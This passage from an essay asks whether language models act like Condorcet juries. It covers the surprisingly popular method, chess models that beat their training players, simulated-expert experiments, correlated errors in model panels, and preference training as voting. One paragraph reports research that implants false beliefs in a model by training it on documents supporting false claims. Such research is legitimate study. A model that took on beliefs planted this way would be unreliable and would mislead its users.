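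### Recovering the truth from a mistaken majority

A crowd can contain enough information to correct its own majority, but the votes alone do not reveal it. In Prelec and colleagues' "surprisingly popular" method, everyone gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

In one study, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said no, most of whom presumably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people predicted on average, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than predicted, and it was correct.

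*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) explains how a majority can be wrong even if everyone reasons well. Suppose two answers, A and B, are initially equally likely. Evidence for A reaches 80 per cent of people if A is true and 70 per cent if B is true, and everyone else gets evidence for B. Anyone who gets evidence for A should give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53. Most people therefore vote for A whichever answer is true. Each person is right 55 per cent of the time on average, but the majority in a very large group is right only half the time.

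Comparing the vote with people's predictions of it reveals which answer is true. Nobody knows whether 80 or 70 per cent of people will vote for A, so everyone predicts a figure in between, about 75 per cent. If A is true, it gets 80 per cent of the vote, which is more than predicted. If B is true, A gets only 70 per cent, so B gets 30 per cent instead of the predicted 25.

Prelec and colleagues prove that asking people how confident they are is not enough to identify the correct answer. They invent two cases with identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, which is possible because people start with different background knowledge.

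| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who vote yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular and correct answer | No | Yes |

The two cases differ only in the predictions. So even a corpus that recorded everyone's answer once, with exactly the right confidence, would not always contain enough information to find the truth.

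The method also works fairly well with real people. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. People mostly predicted nearly even splits on the general knowledge questions, which left little room for surprise. For the artworks, the method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50 to about 25 per cent. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading as a whole, the answer that fits it best will be wrong.

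A corpus does contain some predictions of this kind, such as "Most people think it's Sydney, but the capital of Australia is Canberra," which gives both an answer and a forecast of what others would say. A language model may well learn from such sentences that the popular answer is suspect. But these sentences come almost entirely from people who know the correct answer. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital has no reason to add how many others would agree, so the corpus lacks the average prediction that the method needs, and next-token training does not supply it.

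One could instead ask language models for both the answers and the predictions. *Consensus is Not Verification* reports an experiment that did this with five models. The surprisingly popular answer was not reliably better than a single model's. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time. The method depends on a minority who know the truth and expect to be outvoted, and groups of language models rarely seem to include such a minority.

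## Experiments in which a model outperforms the people it learned from

On most questions, a corpus breaks at least one of the jury theorem's conditions, but this does not imply that a language model trained on that corpus is unreliable. The conditions are sufficient for a large majority to be almost surely right, but they are not necessary. If 51 of 101 voters are always right and the other 50 are always wrong, nearly half of the voters violate the competence condition, yet the majority is always right. Independence is not necessary either, since people who all copy an accurate source are right too.

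Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, pointed out that existing proofs gave only sufficient conditions. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for independent voters of differing competence. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gave necessary as well as sufficient conditions for correlated voters.

When a condition of the theorem fails, we therefore lose one reason to trust a model, but we still don't know how reliable the model is. Several experiments test this more directly by comparing models with the chess players or simulated experts whose output they learned from.

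### Why exact imitation never beats the best source

Zhang and colleagues say a model shows "transcendence" when it scores higher on a test than every expert who produced its training data. They call any source an expert, however unskilled. They assume that each of k experts is equally likely to have answered a given question, so the ideal predictor averages the experts' probabilities.

Suppose the model picks its answers in proportion to these probabilities. This is equivalent to choosing an expert at random for each question and giving that expert's answer. The model's expected score R is therefore the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

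$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert } i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert } i)$$

A model trained on three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 per cent scores 60 per cent. More experts or more data would not help, because the model already imitates its sources perfectly.

### Low temperature as a vote

The proof assumes that the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering the temperature changes this. In the usual formula, a temperature of τ turns the probability q(y) of an answer y into

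$$\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z} q(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1, nothing changes. As τ approaches zero, the most probable answer takes nearly all of the probability.

Take two experts who each give the correct answer 40 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the first gives wrong answer A and the second gives wrong answer B. Averaging the two assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer and 0.3 to each wrong answer. A model that has learned this average is right 40 per cent of the time at temperature τ = 1, the same as each expert. It is right 47 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5, 90 per cent at τ = 0.1, and almost always when τ is near zero.

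This works like a plurality vote in which each expert can split one vote among several answers. The correct answer wins because both experts give it part of their vote, while their errors go to different answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat all its sources at a low enough temperature exactly when always giving the most probable answer beats them all.

The vote can also help when each expert knows only one field. Suppose there are five fields with one expert each, and every question has ten possible answers. Each expert is always right in their own field and guesses at random elsewhere, so each is right 28 per cent of the time on a test that covers the fields equally. On any question, the correct answer gets an average probability of 0.28 and each wrong answer gets 0.08, so a model at a temperature near zero is always right. This depends on the other four experts guessing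 at random, because if they shared a misconception, their wrong answer would get 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also consider a single expert who usually gives the best answer and otherwise picks one at random. A model trained on that expert's output can do better than the expert, because the best answer is still the most common one. The "votes" here are one person's answers on different occasions. So a model that outperforms its sources may have combined the judgments of many people, or it may only have removed the occasional slips that each of them makes.

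### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They gave the models each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained three models, one each on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

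At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first model nearly 500 points above the best player in its training data. At higher temperatures, the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

The gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder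 in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves were less varied in the games with the higher rating limits. However, none of the three models played much above a rating of 1500, so a network of this size that cannot see the board might be unable to play better whatever games it learns from. Training larger networks on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

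*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* described the effect earlier. Maia is a series of chess models that predict human moves at particular ratings, and the article reports that each model plays above the level of the players it learned from. It compares the version for players rated 1100 to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out, but adds that this version still makes many human-like blunders. A blunder that many players at a given level make in the same position is the most probable move there, so lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

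### What the chess players voted on

The theory weights every expert equally, as if each had one vote, but in the chess data a player who plays 500 games contributes about 500 times as much text as someone who plays one. According to *Exploring how Lichess' players spend their playing time, Part 2 of 2*, roughly 20 per cent of players accounted for 80 per cent of the playing time in January 2023, the first month of the training data. If playing time is a fair guide to the number of moves, the effective number of voters was at most about 31 per cent of the number of players. That is still a very large group, so unequal weights probably did little harm here. The same analysis found that players rated above 1500 tended to play slightly more than others, but it does not show whether, among players rated below 1000, the better ones also played more.

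The bigger difference from a jury is that the players rarely faced the same question. Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* notes that the vast majority of positions in real games occur only once. Only one person has "voted" in such a position, so counting moves would return that person's choice. A model can average out mistakes there only by treating different positions as similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and the experiment. They found that the network's internal activations group positions in meaningful ways, such as by which side is winning, and suggest that this grouping lets the network apply what it learned in one position to another.

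The models also wrote their moves one character at a time, so the vote is on each character rather than on whole moves. Suppose 40 per cent of players move a pawn to e4, 25 per cent move a knight to f3 and 20 per cent move a knight to c3. The notation for every knight move begins with N, so N is the most probable first character and the model moves a knight, even though the pawn move is the most popular.

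The first two models did play better than everyone whose games they learned from, but the experiment does not show that they needed many players to do it. The comparison with a "noisy" player rated 1500 is the single-expert case again, where a very large number of games by one person would be enough. An experiment could test whether the number of players matters by training one model on many games by a few players and another on the same number of games by many players.

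### Denoising with simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues varied the number of sources directly. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by about 54,500 facts, and had simulated experts write short paragraphs about it. Each expert had a fixed set of beliefs. In their "denoising" experiment, each belief was independently true with a certain probability, and a false belief replaced one of the entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. Every expert wrote the same number of paragraphs. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and had it complete each fact.

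When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of an individual expert.

This is a real crowd effect. Each expert repeated the same false beliefs in every paragraph, so the corrections had to come from other experts' text. The total amount of text was the same however many experts wrote it, so the model improved with more experts because it learned from more separate sets of beliefs.

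It is also the experiment closest to a jury. The experts wrote equal amounts, stated their own beliefs and made independent errors. On average, about 20 of the 100 experts knew a given fact, and the errors of the other 80 were scattered over many names. Because the experts were right far less than half the time, Condorcet's original theorem does not apply, but List and Goodin's version for several options does. The result confirms that next-token training followed by low-temperature sampling can carry out such a vote when the corpus contains one. The researchers designed this corpus to contain one, as Betz and Richardson did with their simulated authors.

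### Selection

Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so their errors do not cancel out. A model can still outperform all its sources if the people who know a subject write more about it, an effect the researchers call selection.

For two experts, a and b, let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be their expected scores on question x, and let g_a(x) and g_b(x) be the shares of the text about x that they wrote. These shares are the author weights, and they add up to 1. A model that imitates the text exactly scores g_a r_a + g_b r_b on each question. Subtracting the score of a and averaging over the test questions gives the model's lead over a, and doing the same with b gives its lead over b:

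$$\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b-r_a)] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a-r_b)] > 0$$

Both must be positive if the model is to beat both experts. Adding them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big] > 0$$

So, as mentioned earlier, each expert must tend to have more weight on the questions where they are the better of the two.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test divided equally between law and medicine, each scores 70 per cent. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 per cent. The model beats both, even without a lower temperature. The proof that imitation never beats the best source does not apply here, because it assumes that each source has the same weight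 on every question.

The inequality is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is right 90 per cent of the time on every question, the other is right 80 per cent of the time, and the better one writes 60 per cent of the text, the inequality holds, but the model scores only 86 per cent, below the better expert's 90.

In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of some of them. A setting called α, which ranged from 0.8 to 1, controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy s on a cluster wrote down each fact from it that came up with probability

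$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At α = 1, experts wrote only about clusters they knew something about. With enough experts and a high α, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

How strictly do experts have to keep to their subjects? Suppose, to simplify, that a share c of the experts know a fact with certainty and that everyone else shares one false belief about it. Those who know the fact always write it down, and the others write down the false version with probability 1 − α. The true version is then more common only if

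$$c > (1-c)(1-\alpha)$$

If 10 per cent of the experts know the fact, the others must write about it less than one-ninth as often as those who know it, which requires α to be above 0.89. If only 1 per cent know it, α must be above 0.99. The experiment shows that selection can work very well, but when a misconception is widespread, it works only if nearly everyone who holds it stays silent. That may be realistic on technical subjects, but people who hold misconceptions about health or politics often write a lot about them.

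Selection resembles a jury much less than denoising does. In the jury theorem, everyone votes, and adding voters makes the majority more accurate. In selection, most people should not vote, and each additional person who writes about something they do not understand makes the result worse. Selection is more like asking a specialist, and the number of authors matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include a specialist.

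### Generalisation

A model might also answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, but nobody knows both. Answering "Which award did the film's writer receive?" then requires combining what the two people know. Abreu and colleagues call this generalisation and found it harder for models than denoising or selection.

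This experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and experts who wrote only true facts. The training data included 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which one expert knew both steps, so that the model could learn the form of the question. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that no expert could answer, it was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that gives the most common answer of the right type. The model therefore knew both steps for nearly every question but usually failed to combine them.

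Varying the wording of the paragraphs about single facts raised the figure to 37 per cent. Accuracy rose to more than 60 per cent when the researchers trained the model to name the intermediate person before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate step turns the problem into selection, because an expert in the corpus knows the answer to each separate step.

They argue that a model would learn to combine facts because doing so can be simpler than memorising. A model that memorises has to store every two-step answer separately, while one that combines facts needs only the single facts and a method for chaining them. Combining is simpler once the two-step examples in the training data outnumber the single facts by enough to make up for storing the method. The experiment had 80,000 such examples and 54,500 facts, so this condition may well have held. The argument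 assumes that training favours simple solutions.

In generalisation, the people who wrote the corpus contribute premises and the model draws the conclusion. This is not a vote, because nobody in the corpus has an opinion on the question the model answers. A thousand authors can be very useful if each knows a different fact, but repeating the same fact adds almost nothing.

### Contradictory solutions to the same problem

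The errors in the denoising experiment were scattered by design. Krestnikov compared scattered errors with consistent ones by training models on mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent it would give by matching frequencies. A second collection of problems gave nearly the same figure. When the errors followed one of the main consistent false rules, such as always expanding 3 × (x + 2) to 3x + 2 instead of 3x + 6, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size.

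Researchers more often measure such preferences in pairs, checking whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this greatly overstates the effect. A model that only matches frequencies, and cannot tell which wrong answer will appear, divides half of the probability among all the wrong answers. The correct answer is then more probable than any one of them, even if the model has no preference for the truth.

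He showed this with his smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters, by increasing the number of false rules that could produce the wrong answer. In every case, half of the solutions were correct.

| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the correct solution was more probable | Correct solution's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
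| 10 | 90% | 39% |

As the falsehoods became less uniform, the correct solution won more pairs only because each wrong one had a smaller share of the remaining probability. The last column shows that the increase does not reflect a preference for the truth. An earlier version of the paper treated the jump from 47 to 79 per cent as its central evidence, but Krestnikov withdrew that interpretation.

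However, the division among errors does benefit someone who uses the model, as it did in the example of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. When the models with 86 million parameters solved new problems at a temperature of zero, those trained with random errors were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those trained with a consistent false rule. The pairwise figure therefore exaggerates how much a model favours correct answers, but part of what it measures does affect the answers the model gives.

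The model also kept its advantage when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With two random errors for each correct solution, it gave the correct one 45 per cent of the probability, compared with 33 per cent if it had only matched frequencies. With four random errors, it gave the correct one 36 per cent, compared with 20. When the errors all followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution more often than the rule's share of the solutions. It did so in 72 per cent of pairs when the rule produced 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when the rule produced 80 per cent. Comparing pairs does not inflate these figures, because one rule gives only one wrong answer.

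The correct solution lost its advantage over the whole set of possible errors when larger models could learn to predict the wrong answer from the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still got about 65 per cent of the probability when compared with that wrong answer alone. Krestnikov therefore cannot say whether the model had moved towards the false answers or had only become less confident in the correct one.

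Programs wrote all of these solutions, so the corpus had no crowd of authors. Scattered errors did not carry over to the model's answers because nothing in the problem made them predictable, and this would have been true whether one person or thousands had written the solutions.

### Which errors cancel

In these experiments, errors tend to cancel when they differ from one another and nothing in the context predicts which one will appear. Misremembered dates, arithmetic slips and one-off chess blunders are plausible examples. A model can remove such errors even if people make them often, as long as no single error is as common as the correct answer.

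Errors persist in a model when many people make the same one, or when they follow a pattern that the model can learn. A common misconception meets both conditions. The effect is the same whether people copied the error or all made the same mistake in reasoning.

Even a model that has already learned from a large body of ordinary text can come to express false beliefs when it is trained on documents that consistently support them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on documents supporting 40 false claims. The rate at which the model expressed belief in a claim rose from 8 per cent with one document per claim to 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. Slocum and colleagues used far more documents per claim and found that belief in the least plausible claims was still increasing after 10,000.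 Most of the claims in the first experiment were not adopted, so the models' existing knowledge clearly offered some resistance. But agreement among the documents still strengthened belief in the false claims, as it would have for true ones.

The evidence from natural text is thinner. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which he had altered by consistently replacing names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent changes. When the replacements were random, they preferred the original in about 70 per cent of pairs, but he draws no conclusion from this because a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every such pair.

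Zhang and colleagues tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about passages from Wikipedia, and the models scored higher at lower temperatures. This result supports the idea that low temperature removes noise from a model's answers. It doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because the answers were in the passages and nobody had tested those people. That comparison was possible in the chess experiment only because Lichess rates its players. A similar test on ordinary text would need writers of known competence, such as students whose written answers have been marked or forecasters whose predictions have been scored.

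## Whether repeated sampling, panels of models or later training restore a jury

Even if the people who wrote a corpus do not form a jury, someone could try to assemble one after next-token training. The voters might be many answers from one model, several different models, or the people who rate answers during post-training.

### Many answers from one model

The simplest jury is a single model that answers the same question many times, with the most common answer as the verdict. Researchers call this method self-consistency when the model writes out its reasoning each time and only the final answers are counted.

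Repeated answers from one model are more independent than the votes of any human jury. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the answers are independent draws from one distribution as long as the model, the prompt and the settings stay the same. On a yes-or-no question, each answer is right with the same probability p, so Condorcet's formula gives the exact probability that the majority is right, even if p is below one half.

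More samples make the majority more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, but they do not change p. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right 80 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 30 per cent of the time on the other 30. The table shows how many questions the majority gets right on average.

| Samples per question | Right among the 70 | Right among the 30 | Total |
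|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 9.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 6.5 | 69.2 |
| 9 | 68.6 | 3.0 | 71.6 |
| 101 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

The score peaks at nine samples and then falls back to 70, because the other 30 questions act like the earlier trap questions, on which a bigger group does worse.

The votes do not show which questions the model usually gets wrong, because a question it answers correctly 30 per cent of the time tends to produce the same 70–30 split as one it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time.

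Low temperature also favours a model's most probable output, but a vote on final answers has an extra advantage when the model reasons first. If three sound derivations have a probability of 0.2 each and one faulty derivation has 0.4, a model that always writes its most probable derivation is always wrong. A vote combines the three sound ones, for a total of 0.6, and usually gets the right answer. This gain comes from one model's competence.

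Repeated sampling can also improve numerical estimates. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran 960 prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering eight estimation tasks. Combining answers, either from one model or from all three, reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 points. Eight tasks are not many, but some improvement is what statistics predicts. If a model's estimates are off by b on average and scatter independently around that average with variance v, the mean squared error of the average of k estimates is

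$$b^2 + \frac{v}{k}$$

With a bias of b = 30 and a standard deviation of 40, a single estimate has a typical error of 50, and the average of 40 estimates has a typical error of about 31. More samples from the same model cannot reduce the typical error below 30, but adding other models can if their biases point in different directions.

### Panels of different models

Models from different companies make correlated errors, as *Consensus is Not Verification* reported, even though their developers' different choices of training text and methods would seem to make them better jurors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random.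 In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. A tempting wrong option attracts people too, so agreement can easily exceed what random choice would produce.

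Other researchers have calculated the effective number of voters from the correlation between models' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The pairs came from RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections in which one response in each pair is already marked as better.

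| Panel | Voters | Effective number | Average voter right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 2.2 | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| The same three on PKU-SafeRLHF | 3 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Five small open models on RewardBench | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 71% |
| Those five and six leading models on RewardBench | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

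Three independent voters who are each right 92 per cent of the time would have a correct majority 98 per cent of the time. The majority of the three leading models was right only 93 per cent of the time, because the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent voters would. The cause of these shared errors is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues trained some small judge models further on preferences, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training alone probably does not explain the shared errors.

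Hard questions could make errors coincide even if the models had nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent models with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard questions. Their majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of that gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the questions that divide people may not be hard for models.

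A panel with few effective voters can still be useful. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the panel on all three of his collections of questions, but he identified it only after seeing the results. On the task in the table, a model picked at random from the nine would have scored about 4 points below the panel on average. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, describes a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, with only 2.6 effective voters. The panel still outperformed every member. This is a counterexample to a claim by Lefort and colleagues, who tested an early panel of this kind and concluded that a majority should not beat its best member unless the voters are independent.

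*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared panels of people with panels of models. The people and models each rated how likely news headlines were to be real. Some headlines were genuine, and others had been altered by swapping groups such as men and women.

| | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 0.611 | 0.387 |
| Language models | 0.61 | 0.652 | 0.855 |

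The last column gives a statistic that is 0 for independent voters and at most 1. The models were more accurate individually, but the people gained more from voting. As groups grew, the people's accuracy kept improving, while the models' accuracy soon levelled off. Groups that combined people with the strongest models did better than those models alone.

Pooling the models also made a shared bias easier to detect. Only a minority of them showed a statistically significant gender bias individually, but their combined answers did. Averaging probably removed the random variation that had hidden a small bias common to most of them.

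Giving the models unequal weights could reduce the effect of shared errors. Douven (2026) tested this on forecasts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 94 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, all settled after the models' training data ended. He scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A statistical model that had learned weights from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

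The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others', and they were almost unrelated to individual accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative. Douven concludes that the gain comes from combining different patterns of error. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from keeping forecasts close to 0.5, which is an advantage when the alternative is a panel that is often confidently wrong. He found that a formula using only two of the models did nearly as well, with a score of 0.243, and its forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

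The human traders in the same market did much better. On a larger set of 208 questions, Douven compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended. The models' scores, where lower is better, were between 1.6 and 2.6 times as high as the market's.

Another proposal is to let unsure models abstain. In Karge's *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), each voter first answers practice questions and learns whether it was right. It then votes only if it is confident enough that its own p is above one half. A voter with no prior information that gets three practice questions right and two wrong should be about 66 per cent confident that its p is above one half, so it would vote with a threshold of 50 per cent but not 75. Karge proves that a large group of such voters still converges on the truth. The proof assumes that voters are independent and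 that each has a fixed p for the whole class of questions. A model that is right about most questions would therefore still vote on a question that involves a common misconception.

### How divided a good panel looks

Someone who consults several models sees how they split but not which side is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often even an ideal panel of independent, equally competent voters has at least two votes on each side. With 20 voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of such a split is 61 per cent, although the majority is almost certain to be right.

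If individual accuracy is below 80 per cent, a large enough panel is split more often than its majority is right. At 70 per cent accuracy this happens with 14 or more voters, and at 60 per cent with 6 or more. Disagreement among models therefore does not show that the vote has failed.

The size of the lead still matters. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and one answer leads by d votes, the odds that it is correct are

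$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^d$$

With p = 0.7, a vote of 8 to 6 gives odds of (7/3)² that the majority is right, a probability of about 84 per cent. Before anyone sees the votes, a panel of 14 has a correct majority about 94 per cent of the time, so it is reasonable to trust a narrow result less.

When models' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 91 per cent of those, whereas he estimates that nine independent models would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated panels split less often than independent ones, so a user who judged panels by how often they agreed would trust the correlated ones more, although they deserve less trust.

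### Human raters

In post-training, developers ask people for their judgments. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI treated each ranking as a set of choices between two answers. While collecting this training data, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness.

Preference ratings used in later training are much closer to a vote than a corpus is. Raters choose between two answers, use their own judgment, and rate answers even to questions they would not have been interested enough to write about. But "Which answer is better?" combines accuracy with tone, length and usefulness, so it may have no correct answer in the theorem's sense. Someone who rates more pairs also has more influence, as prolific authors do in next-token training.

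Often there is no majority either. OpenAI reported that only one contractor judged most of the comparisons. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If they were independent and equally competent, each would be right about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. But a shared liking for confident answers could produce the same agreement among less competent contractors.

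Developers usually use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score u. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$\sigma(u_A-u_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

If a share s of raters prefer A to B, A's best-fitting score minus B's is log(s/(1 − s)). With only two answers, A therefore scores higher exactly when a majority prefers it.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between the two is

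$$\text{new odds of A}=\text{old odds of A}\times\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the Sydney example, the old odds of Canberra were 3 to 8. If 90 per cent of raters prefer Canberra and β is 1, the new odds are 3/8 × 9, which makes the probability of Canberra 77 per cent. If β is 0.1, the probability is almost 100 per cent. With a weak penalty, then, training on the raters' preferences works much like a majority vote, whereas next-token training reproduces each answer's share of the text.

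The formula depends on the share of raters, not their number. Nine out of ten raters have the same effect as 9,000 out of 10,000, although under the jury theorem the second result is far stronger evidence. The developers choose β, which determines how decisively the model follows the vote.

With more than two answers, the result is no longer a majority vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. The reasoning is short if raters compare every pair of answers equally often. For the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the loss is zero, which means that for every answer i

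$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(u_i-u_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}s_{ij}$$

where s_ij is the share of raters who prefer i to j. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the right side, which is each answer's Borda count per rater.

Suppose raters rank three answers to whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The correct answer is "No". 60 per cent of raters rank the answers "No", "Possibly", "Yes", and the other 40 per cent rank them "Possibly", "Yes", "No".

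| | "No" | "Possibly" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer it to "No" | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share who prefer it to "Possibly" | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share who prefer it to "Yes" | 60% | 100% | – |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer "No" to each of the other answers, but "Possibly" gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to "Yes". The fitted reward model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer "Possibly" to "No", when only 40 per cent do. If the developers had left out "Yes", "No" would have scored highest.

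In List and Goodin's calculations, the Borda count selected the correct option more often than plurality voting did, but the calculations assume independent voters who tend to favour the correct option. Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge how plausible it sounds, and on a difficult chemistry question most of them may prefer a wrong answer stated confidently.

Language models now often replace the raters. Hossain and colleagues describe a common practice in which several models judge each pair and developers keep only the pairs on which enough models agree. The ten judges in their main panel had an effective number of about 3.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would be.

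### Answers that a program can check

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts, the program grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

A reliable check can find a correct answer even when most attempts disagree with it. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1 per cent of its attempts and usually makes the same mistake. A majority vote among 500 attempts would almost certainly be wrong, but there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them is correct. The check will find that attempt, and training can then build on it.

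A check can pass flawed work. A set of tests can miss a bug, faulty reasoning can lead to the right number, and an answer key can contain its author's mistakes. After training, people also ask the model questions that no program can check. For these questions, the model's record on checked problems is evidence of its general ability, as exam results are for a student. That evidence is stronger for problems similar to the checked ones than for questions about medieval history, for example.

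### A machine-checked proof

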